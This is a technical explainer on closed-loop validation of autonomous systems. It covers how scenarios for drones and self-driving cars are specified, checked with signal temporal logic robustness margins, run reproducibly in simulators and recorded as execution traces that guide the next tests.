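# Closed-loop validation of autonomous systems: using execution traces to refine test scenarios

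## What the validation loop is and how it differs from one-shot testing

Closed-loop validation tests autonomous systems, such as drones, robots and self-driving cars, by using the results of earlier tests to determine later ones. Engineers put the system through a situation, usually in a simulator, and record what happens. They then use what they learn from the recording to write or choose the next situation. In one-shot testing, engineers generate a set of situations, run them and score them, but don't use the scores to decide what to test next.

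Most of this testing happens in simulation, since testers can't produce a storm for every software update and some tests would endanger people. But there are far more possible situations than anyone can simulate, so testers have to choose which ones to run. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers who work on self-driving systems and identified several shortcomings, including that existing techniques struggle to cover the diversity of rare cases. One response is feedback, which means using the results of one test to choose the next. If a drone barely copes with a gust in one test, that is a reason to focus the next test on gusts. Only experiments can settle whether this finds more failures than the same number of tests without feedback.

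### A drone that loses its target

*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) explains its design for a validation loop with the example of a drone that has to track a missing person through a forested canyon. The wind and the quality of the drone's satellite positioning (such as GPS) both vary. In one run, the drone loses the person near dense foliage just as gusts hit it and the positioning signal degrades. The analysis of that run leads to new tests with stronger gusts, a different path for the person, or a signal that degrades earlier.

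The *system under test* is the autonomous system, or the part of it, whose behaviour the engineers want to validate. In the canyon example, it is the drone's flight and tracking software, though an engineer could narrow it to the tracker alone. A *scenario* describes the test situation over time, including the place (the terrain and trees), the conditions (the wind), the other actors (the walking person), the disturbances (the moment when the signal degrades) and the task (to keep tracking). A scenario is *concrete* once every parameter has a value, so that a simulator can run it. For example, "gusty" has to be specified as something like a gust of 12 metres per second at the ninetieth second.

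Each run produces an *execution trace*, a time-stamped record of the system's behaviour and the state of its surroundings. The *oracle* is the rule for judging from the trace whether the system behaved acceptably. Agrawal and colleagues do not specify an oracle for the canyon, but a plausible one would be that the drone fails if the person stays out of the camera's view for more than ten seconds. Some oracles also return a *robustness margin*, a number that measures how far the run was from breaking the rule.

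The trace is more useful because it covers the surroundings as well as the drone. The drone's own log could show a developer when the tracker lost its target. Recording the wind and signal quality on the same clock also shows what else was happening at that moment. In this case, foliage, gusts and poor positioning coincided, and a single run cannot separate their effects. A second run with the person on a path away from the trees would help. If the drone still loses its target, the foliage was not necessary for the failure. Similarly, degrading the signal before the gusts begin would help separate the effects of the signal and the wind. Stronger gusts are less useful for finding the cause, because the drone has already failed in weaker ones, though they could show how much worse the failure gets.

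The canyon mission is a hypothetical example from a four-page paper about an early design. Agrawal and colleagues report no experiment, and the mission has not been run even in simulation. The paper is useful because it clearly explains what such a loop would need, but it is not evidence that one works.

### Two meanings of "closed loop"

The phrase "closed loop" already had another meaning in this field that is easy to confuse with this one. In *closed-loop simulation*, the surroundings respond to the system's actions during a run. When a gust pushes the drone to the left, its next camera image shows the canyon from the new position, and the drone has to decide what to do from there. In open-loop evaluation, the system's decisions don't affect what happens next. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how this works for self-driving cars, where the evaluator compares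 the software's planned path with the path an expert took in recorded data.

There are intermediate cases. *DriveE2E* (2025), which presents a benchmark for self-driving software, distinguishes between where the vehicle's observations come from and how other road users move. Its simulator generates new observations as the vehicle moves, but the other road users follow recorded paths and do not react to the vehicle. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies other benchmarks similarly. In NAVSIM v1, the driving software plans once from recorded observations, and the evaluator simulates that plan for a few seconds in a scene that does not react. NAVSIM v2 adds a second stage, with synthetic observations that depend on what the software did in the first. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop, with traffic that reacts throughout the run.

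*Closed-loop validation* is a testing workflow in which feedback from one run shapes the next version of the scenario. Two papers from May 2026 use "loop" in different senses. In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026), a closed-loop scenario is one whose actors react to the vehicle under test. *Decoupled Intelligence* (2026), which describes a set of AI agents that write traffic simulations, uses "open-loop" to mean that the agents get no chance to repair a simulation after running it. On the harder tasks, the agents succeeded 30% of the time without a repair and 50% with one, and a second repair brought no further improvement. These repairs fit the workflow meaning, but the feedback is limited because the agents were fixing faults in the scenario itself, such as trips with no possible route, rather than looking for weaknesses in a vehicle.

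Whether the other actors react to the system under test is independent of whether each result helps choose the next scenario. An engineer can run a thousand scenarios in a fully reactive simulator without using any result to choose the next one, or can use every result that way while the other actors follow fixed paths. With fixed paths, some failures will occur only because the other actors could not react. For example, a car that follows a recorded path will drive straight into a vehicle that has braked in front of it. If the analysis treats that collision as a weakness of the system under test, the loop will produce more scenarios of the same kind.

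### What each stage hands to the next

Agrawal and colleagues divide validation into three transformations: specification, execution and interpretation. Each turns one artefact, a file or record that both people and programs can use, into another. Large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and write text, do part of the work at every stage.

Specification turns what the developer wants to find out into a structured scenario. For the canyon, the scenario would state the objective (track the person), the environment (terrain, wind, satellite reception), the moving actors, and the stressors (conditions meant to make the task hard). An LLM can draft this from a written requirement and suggest variations, and the developer then reviews the draft. Because the scenario is an explicit, versioned document, a colleague can later see what the test assumed.

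Simulators represent wind, sensors and moving objects differently, so a developer who changes simulator currently has to encode the same test again by hand. In the proposed design, an LLM-based agent translates the general scenario into the settings and commands of a particular simulator. It also fixes the random seeds and the timing of events so that developers can compare runs. Running the scenario produces what Agrawal and colleagues call the Scenario Trace, which links the drone's actions and internal state to the changing environment.

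In the interpretation step, an LLM considers the scenario, the simulator settings and the trace together. It summarises the relevant stretch of the trace, matches it to the parts of the scenario that were active at the time, and proposes explanations and follow-up tests. These tests would include refined scenarios; *counterfactual scenarios*, which change chosen conditions of an earlier run to see whether the outcome changes; and *regression scenarios*, which preserve a past failure so that developers can rerun it after each software change. Agrawal and colleagues want every explanation to cite specific events and time windows, and they treat all LLM output as a proposal for the developer to check.

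They contrast this with the view of validation as "a sequence of tool invocations". A developer can call a scenario generator, then a simulator, then a log analyser, and get an answer, but the connection between the three tends to get lost. Suppose the log shows a drop in signal quality at second 94. The scenario may have specified that drop, or it may have been a side effect of the canyon walls. If the scenario is a script for one simulator and the log is a table of numbers, the developer has to reconstruct the answer from memory. A program that writes the next scenario has no such memory, so it can carry the signal loss forward only if the loss is an identifiable item in the scenario, with a matching item in the trace. The argument for shared artefacts is therefore strongest for a loop, though they would also help people who test by hand.

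Agrawal and colleagues write that automation could cut validation effort by 50% to 80%, a range that comes from their initial interviews with practitioners. They do not report how many people they asked or how those people arrived at the range. The practitioners were talking about automating tool orchestration and data analysis, which would save the same effort even if the results never influenced another test, so the range is not an estimate of the value of feedback.

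### Four ways to organise the same test

The simplest way to test the drone is with a single tool call. *DroneReqValidator* (2023) describes such a tool, which Agrawal and Zhang helped to build. It generates a realistic environment from the developer's constraints, monitors the drone against predefined safety parameters, and produces an acceptance report. For the canyon mission, the developer would set the wind and terrain, start the run, and read in the report that something went wrong. The tool stops there. The developer may well decide to try stronger gusts, but that decision goes unrecorded unless someone writes it down.

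A fixed chain automates more of the steps. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one from LLM agents and applied it to a similar search-and-rescue test. Each agent passes its output to the next, from the scenario through to the analysis. The chain includes some feedback, but only while the agents are preparing the test, before the simulator starts. If the drone loses its target, the developer gets a report on the trace that describes the failure better than a pass/fail verdict would, but the chain takes no further action.

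In an integrated toolset, the order of the steps isn't fixed, and a person chooses each one. For example, *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing motion planners, the software that decides where a self-driving car goes next. The user types a request into a chat window, and an LLM-based router assigns it to one of five actions: modify the scenario, tune the planner, run a test, analyse the results, or answer a general question. The best model scored 0.997 at this routing, while a hand-written set of keyword rules got 45.5% of the same requests right.

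The router, however, predicts what the user wants. Gao and colleagues define a modification function that takes a scenario and a user's request and returns a new scenario. A separate analysis function takes the outcome of a run and returns text for the user to read. No function takes an outcome and returns a scenario. With a similar toolset for drones, the developer would ask why the drone lost its target, read the answer, and type a request for stronger gusts. Each step is quicker than it would be with separate tools, but a person still has to turn the result into the next test.

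The fourth arrangement is the loop that Agrawal and colleagues propose, in which the developer reviews a next scenario suggested by the analysis instead of having to think of one. This loop depends heavily on the analysis, and the experience with PlannerForge is a reason for caution. Gao and colleagues scored their other modules but did not check the analysis module against known answers, and they report that it sometimes made claims that the run logs did not support. A person reading such a claim can disregard it, but the loop turns it into the next test.

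Mechanical errors would also add up. When Gao and colleagues ran 200 requests through their chained modules, 165 made it through every stage with a commercial LLM and 156 with an open-source one. Modifying the scenario was one of the two steps that lost the most, losing 9% of the scenarios that reached it with the commercial LLM and 8% with the open-source one. That is tolerable in a single pass, but a loop modifies scenarios on every pass, so it needs some way to detect a broken one and try again.

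These arrangements differ in how much of the work is automated, which is not quite the same as whether the loop is closed. A developer with a single tool who studies every trace and uses it to write the next scenario is doing closed-loop validation, though the process is slow and depends on the developer's time and memory. An automated chain that produces ten thousand scored runs is still one-shot testing if nobody uses them to design the next batch.

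### Changing the test or changing the system

PlannerForge has its own feedback path, but it adjusts the planner rather than the test scenarios. Its analysis module can recommend new cost weights, the numbers that set the relative importance of the planner's aims, such as keeping its distance from obstacles. A tuning module then writes these weights into the planner's configuration. Gao and colleagues ran the same 400 scenarios with the default weights and with the tuned ones. With tuning, the planner's success rate rose from 50.4% to 70.2%, and the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 19.0% to 8.4%.

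That is a large improvement in the planner. The tests stayed the same on purpose, so that any difference in the results had to come from the planner. Closed-loop validation instead keeps the system fixed and changes the scenario, in order to learn more about the system as it is. A *lower* success rate can then be good news, because it may mean that the new scenarios expose a weakness that the old ones missed. For the drone, moving the missing person to a path away from the trees would be validation, whereas improving the tracker's software after the failure would be development.

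Engineers need to change both the system and the test scenarios, usually in alternation. Changing both at once makes the results hard to interpret. If the developer retunes the tracker and also softens the gusts, and the drone then keeps its target, the developer learns little about the effect of either change.

Feedback also may not explain much of the tuning result. Gao and colleagues tuned the planner in fifteen separate rounds, on batches of 50 to 400 scenarios, and the LLM returned the same configuration every time. Their formal definition of the tuning function includes the current settings and the user's request as inputs, but not test outcomes. The simplest explanation is that the LLM could already produce a sensible set of weights for that kind of request and would have proposed it regardless of the test results.

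### Where the idea comes from

Agrawal and colleagues present their design as a generalisation of model-based testing, a family of methods that Utting, Pretschner and Legeard (2011), in *A taxonomy of model-based testing approaches*, trace to the 1970s. The tester writes a model of how the software should behave, a program derives test cases from the model, and the tester runs them and compares the results with the model's predictions. In one of their examples, an online bookshop, the model predicts that a query for *War and Peace* returns a price of $19.50, and the test fails if the shop returns anything else.

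Offline model-based testing generates every test before running any of them. Testers can therefore store the tests, rerun them after each software change and spread them over many machines, but the results cannot influence the tests. The only feedback comes earlier, when testers check the model against the requirements and find that the requirements were wrong.

Online testing is different, because the testing program chooses each step in response to what the system has just done. Veanes, Campbell and colleagues (2005), in *Online Testing with Model Programs*, describe how this worked in Spec Explorer, a tool that several Microsoft product groups used daily. They treat a test as a game between the tool and the software. At each turn the tool looks at the actions that the model allows in the current state, and picks one at random in proportion to its weight:

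probability of an action = its weight ÷ the sum of the weights of all the actions available

The weights can depend on the state of the model. Suppose the software manages a stack, a list of items with a maximum size. If the weight of the "add" action is the maximum size minus the current size, the tool adds items less often as the stack fills. Another kind of weight starts at a number the tester chooses and drops by one each time the tool uses the action, until the tool stops using it for the rest of the run. This second kind of weight resets at the start of the next run. Online testing therefore feeds the system's outputs back into the test only within a run, so it is closer to a reactive simulation than to a loop that learns from one run to the next.

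Feedback between runs has a clearer precedent in computer chip design. Before a chip goes into production, engineers simulate the design with huge numbers of semi-random inputs and record its coverage, meaning which of a long list of events the tests have triggered so far. Fine and Ziv (2003), in *Coverage Directed Test Generation for Functional Verification using Bayesian Networks*, describe how engineers at the time read the coverage reports, worked out which events were missing, and adjusted the directives, the settings that steer the random test generator. They then ran the generator again, repeating the process until they met the exit criteria in their test plan. This was closed-loop validation by hand. The manual work had become a bottleneck, and coverage-directed test generation was an attempt to automate it.

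Earlier systems had done so with genetic algorithms or with fixed rules for changing the directives. Fine and Ziv used a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. The directives are weights. A generator might, for example, produce read commands with weight 20, write commands with weight 20, and combined read-and-write commands with weight 5. Fine and Ziv first ran simulations to learn which directives tended to produce which events. Then they turned the question around with Bayes' rule:

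P(directive | event) = P(event | directive) × P(directive) ÷ P(event)

If the tests have rarely produced a response from the chip, the engineer enters that response into the network as though it had occurred, and the network calculates which mix of commands most probably led to it. The generator then uses those probabilities as its new weights. Fine and Ziv tried the method on a model of a PowerPC processor's pipeline and on a mainframe's storage control unit, and reached their coverage goals in both.

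In their *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification*, Bennett and Eder (2025) call coverage-directed generation a mature industry standard, used in about 70% of real projects. Researchers have applied machine learning to automate its decisions since the late 1990s, but in industry, experts still direct most of the random simulation. Bennett and Eder also report that as coverage rises, more and more of the new tests add nothing, and the last tenth of the list is often the hardest to reach.

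Some systems now use LLMs in this loop too. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes several that repeatedly generate tests, simulate them, read the coverage report and revise the prompt. In *AgentDV* (2026), the program picks a region of the chip design that no test has reached and prompts an LLM to write a test for it. The program keeps the new test only if it runs and increases coverage. If the test crashes, the program sends the LLM the error message and has it try once more. The loop stops after five rounds, or after two in a row without progress.

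Engineers testing a chip can list in advance what the tests ought to reach, although Bennett and Eder point out that even complete coverage does not guarantee a design without bugs. For a drone in a canyon, nobody has a complete list of the ways in which wind, trees, radio signals and a wandering person can combine. Agrawal and colleagues therefore want to feed back an explanation of why the drone failed, which is more informative than a list of gaps but much harder to verify. A program like AgentDV can check from one simulation whether a new test increased coverage. To check an explanation of the drone's failure, an engineer needs at least one more run, with a scenario precise enough to change only the suspected cause.

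## Writing a scenario that can be run, checked and revised

A scenario usually starts as a sentence, such as "a car turns right at an intersection while a bike crosses the street." *SceML* (2021), which presents a graphical tool for building driving scenarios, uses this example to show how engineers turn a description into something a simulator can run. They first replace the words with ranges. The lane is 2.5 to 3.5 metres wide, the car moves at 1.0 to 2.0 m/s, and the bike at 0.8 to 1.2 m/s. Then they pick one value from each range, such as a 3.0-metre lane, a car at 1.3 m/s and a bike at 1.0 m/s.

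Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, gave these levels the names the field still uses. The sentence is a *functional* scenario, the set of ranges is a *logical* scenario, and the version with single values is a *concrete* scenario. One logical scenario yields many concrete ones. In steps of 0.1, the three ranges above allow 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 combinations, and a fourth parameter with ten values would raise that to 6,050.

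ASAM's *6.3 Scenario abstraction*, part of a standard from an industry body for automotive testing and simulation, adds a level between the sentence and the ranges. An *abstract* scenario describes the intended situation, including how the values depend on one another, in a formal language that a program can read. Plain ranges leave out those dependencies, so some combinations are impossible. In one of ASAM's examples, the ranges allow a car to start at rest, finish at 40 km/h, and travel from the 25-metre mark to the 350-metre mark in 24 seconds. A car that accelerates steadily from rest to 40 km/h covers only about 133 metres in that time, so it would have to go much faster in the middle and then brake.

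A validation loop also has to go in the other direction, from a concrete failure to a more general scenario. ASAM recommends that engineers identify the relationship that made the failure special and write it down. Suppose the car hits the bike at the speeds above. The speeds themselves may matter less than both arriving at the crossing point together. An abstract scenario can keep that timing and vary everything else, whereas a program that only makes small changes to the speeds will often lose the timing.

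### What the record has to contain

A program can only revise what the scenario makes explicit. Agrawal and colleagues' list of objective, environment, actors and stressors is a good start, but a loop also needs the permitted ranges and a history of changes. Here is an invented record for the bike case:

| Part of the record | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Always keep more than 1.5 m from the bike | Same |
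| Objective | Turn right at the intersection | Same |
| Conditions | Daylight, dry road, 3.0 m lane | Same |
| Other actors | Bike crossing at 1.0 m/s | Bike crossing at 1.2 m/s |
| Disturbance | Camera fails for 0.5 s as the bike appears | Same |
| Permitted bike speed | 0.8 to 1.2 m/s | Same |
| Random seed | 17 | Same |
| Reason for change | First version | Car came within 1.7 m of the bike |

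The permitted range stops the program from producing a "failure" with a bike at motorway speed. Engineers can use the link to the requirement to find which tests to revisit if they later raise the minimum clearance to 2 metres. Because the two versions differ only in the bike's speed, engineers can attribute a different outcome to that change, provided the simulator gives the same result when they repeat a run.

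Drone scenarios need a longer record. *UAVBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2025) defines one with fifteen parts, including the aircraft, the weather, the airspace, the mission, obstacles, communication limits and faults. Each fault has a start time, a type, a duration and a severity. A program could therefore make the canyon drone's positioning signal fail earlier by changing only the fault's start time.

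Some of the permitted ranges in UAVBench are looser than they look. Ferrag and colleagues note that real missions typically last several minutes, and they require at least 600 simulation steps to rule out trivially short flights. But they allow steps as short as 0.01 seconds, so a six-second flight would meet the requirement.

### Scenic, OpenSCENARIO and schemas

Scenic is a programming language that treats a scenario as a probability distribution. The engineer writes a program with random values in it, and each run of the program produces a different scene. According to *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, Scenic generates scenes at random until one meets all of the engineer's constraints. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, give an example of such a constraint, where "ego" is the vehicle under test:

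`require (10 < distance from ego to car1 <= 16)`

A program can easily change the two numbers or add another line, but each added constraint rules out more of the random scenes. If three independent constraints each rule out nine scenes in ten, Scenic will need a thousand attempts on average to find a scene that satisfies all three. Changing what happens over time is also harder than changing the starting scene, because the engineer has to specify in detail how the scenario unfolds.

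ASAM (2026) develops two forms of OpenSCENARIO in parallel. The XML form describes precise movements as triggers and actions, such as a truck braking when the car gets within a certain distance. The DSL (domain-specific language) form describes the intended situation and can leave the details open. *OSC2Runner* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) estimates that a typical scenario takes 150 to 300 lines in XML and 20 to 50 in the DSL, though far more tools support the XML. A program can reliably find and edit a value in an XML file, but the standard check covers only syntax, so an edited scenario may pass and still make no sense.

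The DSL makes it easier to keep related values consistent. In Gamage and Gamage's example, a truck overtakes the car and cuts in front of it. The script defines the truck's speed as the car's speed plus 12.42 mph. If a program raises the car's speed, the truck speeds up too and still overtakes it.

The drawback is that another program has to find values that fit the description. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system that does this. It divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and a logic solver plans which cell each vehicle should occupy at each time step. A motion planner then turns the plan into realistic driving. A monitor compares the execution trace with the original description and rejects any run that doesn't match.

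Bartocci and colleagues tried this on seven scenarios, such as overtaking and dodging an obstacle. When the solver chose all the values, all ten runs of each scenario matched its description, but the runs were very similar because the solver tended to change only the last step of its previous plan. When they sampled the parameters at random instead, the runs varied much more, but some no longer matched the description and others timed out. A loop that generates variations on an interesting run will probably lose some of them in the same way.

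The third option is to have an LLM fill in a schema, a fixed list of fields with rules about what each may contain. UAVBench works this way. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) also uses a schema, and reports that small language models produced better scenarios when the prompt presented the schema as TypeScript code rather than in the schema's own format. This is probably because the models had seen more code in training.

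Schemas are the easiest form to edit automatically, since each change is a new value in a known field. They are the least flexible when a revision needs something the designers left out. For example, UAVBench's weather block has one wind speed, one direction and one gust strength, so it cannot represent a canyon where the wind is calm along one wall and strong along the other.

LLMs can also write programs in the richer languages, but the evidence on how well they do it is dated. Saha and colleagues used an existing tool, ScenicNL, to generate Scenic code from eight written descriptions, and only three of the programs compiled. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and prompted it once per description, so current models given a chance to fix their errors would probably do much better. Code can also compile and still be wrong, which is a more lasting problem. For a rule about stop signs, ScenicNL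 repeatedly generated code that used arbitrary intersections, most of which had traffic lights.

In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, an LLM translates a description into constraints, with distances and speeds as named variables, and a solver finds values that satisfy them. The translation takes minutes but happens once per scenario, while the solver usually needs a fraction of a second. This suits a loop because most revisions change a value or a constraint and would not need the LLM again.

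### Why driving formats suit drones and ships poorly

Driving scenario formats are designed for roads. An OpenSCENARIO script can place a car in lane 3, 50 metres along the road, and have it change lanes to the right. A drone over a canyon has no road lane to follow, and neither does a ship. The drone's altitude matters as much as its position on the map, and the ship drifts with the current even when its engines are off. Agrawal and colleagues argue that existing scenario languages represent such disturbances poorly, along with unreliable positioning and encounters with animals or other kinds of vehicle.

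The DSL's vocabulary covers only on-road driving, but ASAM designed it so that users can extend it. Adding a word such as "gust" is easier than making a simulator produce one. OSC2Runner links each action in the language to a function in CARLA, a driving simulator, so a new flight action would need a new function and a simulator that models flight. *AURORA* (2026), a system for scenarios with both drones and cars, instead represents the road and the airspace in one graph and runs CARLA in step with AirSim, a drone simulator.

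### Turning a requirement into a number

"Keep a safe distance from the bike" is too vague for a program to check. Engineers can make it precise with *signal temporal logic* (STL), a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. In STL, the requirement becomes:

always (clearance > 1.5 m)

*Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) credits Maler and Nickovic (2004) with the version that gives a true or false answer, and Fainekos and Pappas (2006) with the version that gives a number, called the robustness margin. For this requirement, the margin is the minimum clearance over time, minus 1.5.

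Suppose the simulator records clearances of 4.0, 2.1, 1.7 and 2.6 metres in version 1 of the bike scenario. Subtracting the required 1.5 metres gives 2.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.1. The margin is the smallest of these, 0.2, so the car met the requirement but the run was a near miss. If the minimum clearance in version 2 is 1.2 metres, the margin is −0.3 and the car has failed. A pass/fail verdict would not show how close version 1 came to failing, and search programs can use the margin to move towards failures.

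Clearance alone is not enough, since a car that never moves keeps its distance from the bike perfectly. The requirement should add that the car eventually gets at least 5 metres past the intersection, say within 20 seconds. STL combines such parts with a few rules:

| Requirement | Robustness margin |
|---|---|
| always A | the smallest margin of A during the period |
| eventually A | the largest margin of A during the period |
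| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |

If the car in version 1 gets 8 metres past the intersection in time, the second part has a margin of 3. The combined margin is the smaller of 0.2 and 3, which is 0.2. If the car instead waits 4 metres from the bike and never enters the intersection, its clearance margin is 2.5, but the second margin is below −5 because the car is still short of the intersection. The combined margin is then also below −5.

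A run met the requirement if its margin is positive and violated it if the margin is negative. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) proves this for a more expressive logic. A margin of exactly zero is inconclusive, because a clearance of 1.5 metres satisfies a requirement of at least 1.5 metres but violates a requirement of more than 1.5 metres.

Because "always" takes the minimum, only the worst moment affects the score. A car that comes as close as 1.2 metres to the bike for an instant gets the same score, −0.3, as one that stays at that distance for ten seconds. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes a measure that takes the rest of the run into account.

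Combining quantities in different units causes more trouble. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* gives the example of a car that must keep its engine at or below 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and its speed at or below 100. In one run the car broke both limits. The engine's violation was numerically larger because engine speeds run into the thousands, so the combined margin did not show that the car was also speeding. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the scale problem and adds that the choice of units can affect how efficiently a program finds failures.

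The margin of a requirement joined by "or" can also mislead. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) considers a requirement that a car either stay below a speed of 50 for ten seconds or exceed 2,700 rpm at some point within thirty. In its example, the car's speed never exceeds 5 and its engine never exceeds 1,000 rpm. The margins are 45 and −1,700, and the combined margin is the larger of the two, 45. The car is nowhere near its speed limit, since the speed margin can never exceed 50, but 45 looks close to failure because the combined margin can range from −70 to 2,100.

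The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by its operating range before combining them. This makes the numbers comparable, but whoever sets the ranges also decides how many metres of clearance count as much as one second of delay. Engineers can avoid that decision by keeping a separate margin for each requirement, but the search must then use several numbers instead of one.

### Checks before simulation

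Some broken scenarios are easy to catch before anyone runs them. The simplest check compares a scenario with its schema and rejects it if a field is missing or contains text where a number should be. A compiler does the equivalent for scenarios written in a scenario language. OSC2Runner first checks the grammar, then checks that every name refers to something that exists and that the values obey the rules of the driving vocabulary.

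Checks on geometry come next. In UAVBench, the maximum altitude has to be higher than the minimum, and every waypoint has to lie inside the permitted flying area. Checks on physics are more demanding. Ferrag and colleagues estimate the power a drone uses from its hovering power, its speed and how sharply it manoeuvres, and they require that:

energy used ≤ (1 − reserve fraction) × battery capacity

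A drone with a 100 watt-hour battery and a 20% reserve has 80 usable watt-hours, so it can fly for 24 minutes if it draws 200 watts. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that a scenario that requires it to search for half an hour is impossible.

Without the check, the simulator would run the whole mission, the drone would run out of power, and the oracle would record a failure. A one-shot test would waste only that simulation, but a closed loop could waste many more by generating variations on the failure as if it were a discovery. Modified scenarios also break fairly often, as the PlannerForge results showed.

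Strict checks can reject useful scenarios. The consistency requirement in Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer excludes only unintended inconsistencies, since testers may later inject faults on purpose. A filter that rejected every scenario with a bad positioning signal would reject the canyon test. The physical formulas are also approximations, so a scenario near the limit may fail the check even though it is possible.

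Passing the checks also does not show that a scenario is useful. UAVBench contains 50,000 scenarios that passed, but Ferrag and colleagues used them to give LLMs multiple-choice questions about flying. That evaluation does not show how many of the scenarios would work in a flight simulator, or how many would expose a weakness in a real drone's software.

### Deriving scenarios from the requirement

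Engineers can also start from a formal requirement and work out which situations would test it. Many traffic rules have a precondition (when the rule applies) and a postcondition (what the driver must then do). For example, if a car overtakes a bicycle, it has to keep a safe distance until it is in front. Even a realistic scenario cannot test this rule if the car never overtakes.

STADA generates scenarios that are meant to meet the precondition. Its requirements are written in LTLf, a logic similar to STL that gives only true or false, with no robustness margin. STADA first lists the distinct ways to satisfy the precondition. For example, "A or B" becomes three cases: only A, only B, or both. For each case, it builds a graph of the objects and their relationships, discards contradictory graphs (a vehicle can't be both ahead of and behind another), and uses Scenic to create a starting scene.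 It then plans varied routes for the vehicles. During the run, it slows vehicles that are ahead of the car under test and speeds up those behind it, so that they stay close enough to interact.

Saha and colleagues tested STADA on rules from Virginia's driving laws, with two AI driving systems in CARLA. The rules had 21 distinct cases, of which 15 were physically possible. STADA produced 12 of the 15 with each driving system. The best alternative, which placed ten times as many vehicles at random, produced 5. STADA overtook it after 10 to 12 of its 80 simulations.

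One of the missing cases came from a rule that required two vehicles, both still short of an intersection, to be at it together in the next frame, a twentieth of a second later. No method achieved that. When Saha and colleagues changed "in the next frame" to "eventually", STADA succeeded with both driving systems, so the obstacle was the wording of the formula, and more simulations would not have helped. Another rule applied when the car overtook a vehicle by using the opposite lane. STADA planned the route, but neither driving system followed it.

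These results measure how often the tests reached the right situation, not how many driving errors they found. STADA also works out its cases in advance, so it is a form of one-shot testing. But its list could be a sensible starting point for a loop, and it shows which situations no test has reached yet.

As the refusal to overtake shows, whether a scenario happens as intended depends partly on the system under test. In a left-turn test, a cautious car may reach the intersection so late that the oncoming vehicle has already gone. The car then passes the test without having to respond to that vehicle.

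*Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines each scenario as three stages that the trace must contain, and evaluates the car's response separately. For a cut-in, another vehicle has to start in the next lane, move into the car's lane within a metre of the car and in its view, and finish between 0.5 and 10 metres ahead of it. Rong, Wang and colleagues also wrote a program that adjusts the other vehicles' speeds, routes and roles during the run to make the interaction happen. The program completed all three stages in each of six kinds of scenario with two simple driving policies that they had not used for tuning. OSC2Runner, which follows a fixed script, averaged one stage out of three on the cut-in after 30 attempts.

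## Running the scenario and recording a trace that can be compared

Comparing two versions of a scenario, such as the two in the bike example, makes sense only if repeated runs of each version give the same result, and in many simulators they don't. Careful preparation removes some of this variation. To handle the rest, engineers have to repeat runs and record enough to see where they diverged.

### From the scenario file to a run

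The first step is to translate the scenario for the simulator. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, adapted a drone-testing tool for ANYbotics, a company that makes four-legged inspection robots. An engineer writes a file specifying the size and position of each obstacle and the robot's start, goal and settings. An interface program turns the file into commands for the robot's software and the Gazebo simulator. Because the test generator never interacts directly with the robot's software or the simulator, the testing tools needed only about 600 lines of new code, although the whole integration took three months.

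Next, engineers set fixed values for whatever the scenario leaves open. By default, CARLA gives each of the other vehicles a random type, shape and size, and its traffic program has a separate random seed. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) fixed both, along with the timing of the traffic lights, and used synchronous mode, in which the simulator advances only on a command from the testing program. In asynchronous mode, the simulator runs as fast as the computer allows, so a slow computer can change how far the car travels before its software reacts.

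Software versions can also affect results. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin write in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* that CARLA 0.9.15 has a known fault in its collision detection. A release without the fault could report different collisions for the same driving.

The simulator then places the actors and starts the run. If a trigger depends on the position of the car under test, and the car drives a little slower in a second run, another vehicle may cut in later even though the scenario file is the same. The trace therefore needs to include when each trigger fired.

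The trace should also record why the run ended. The ANYbotics tool distinguishes between runs where the robot reached its goal, runs where its own safety layer stopped it close to an obstacle, and runs where it ran out of time. At narrow gaps, one experimental navigation program sometimes entered too aggressively and triggered a safety stop, and sometimes searched for another route until time ran out. These two failures call for different follow-up tests.

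### What the trace has to contain

For the canyon drone, a useful trace would contain at least the following:

| Part of the trace | Example |
|---|---|
| State of the system | Position, speed and heading, as the drone estimates them |
| Mode and mission phase | Searching, tracking or returning home |
| Surroundings | Wind, signal quality, and the true positions of the drone, the person and the trees |
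| Events | A gust starts, the tracker loses the person, a command arrives |
| Provenance | Scenario version, random seed, settings, and versions of the simulator and drone software |
| Common clock | Simulated time, the same for every entry |

Drone software already records much of what the system senses and does. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) uses logs from PX4, an open-source autopilot. The logs contain sensor readings, satellite positioning, commands and motor signals, as well as the autopilot's original waypoints and the ones the obstacle-avoidance module substituted. The true state of the surroundings has to come from the simulator.

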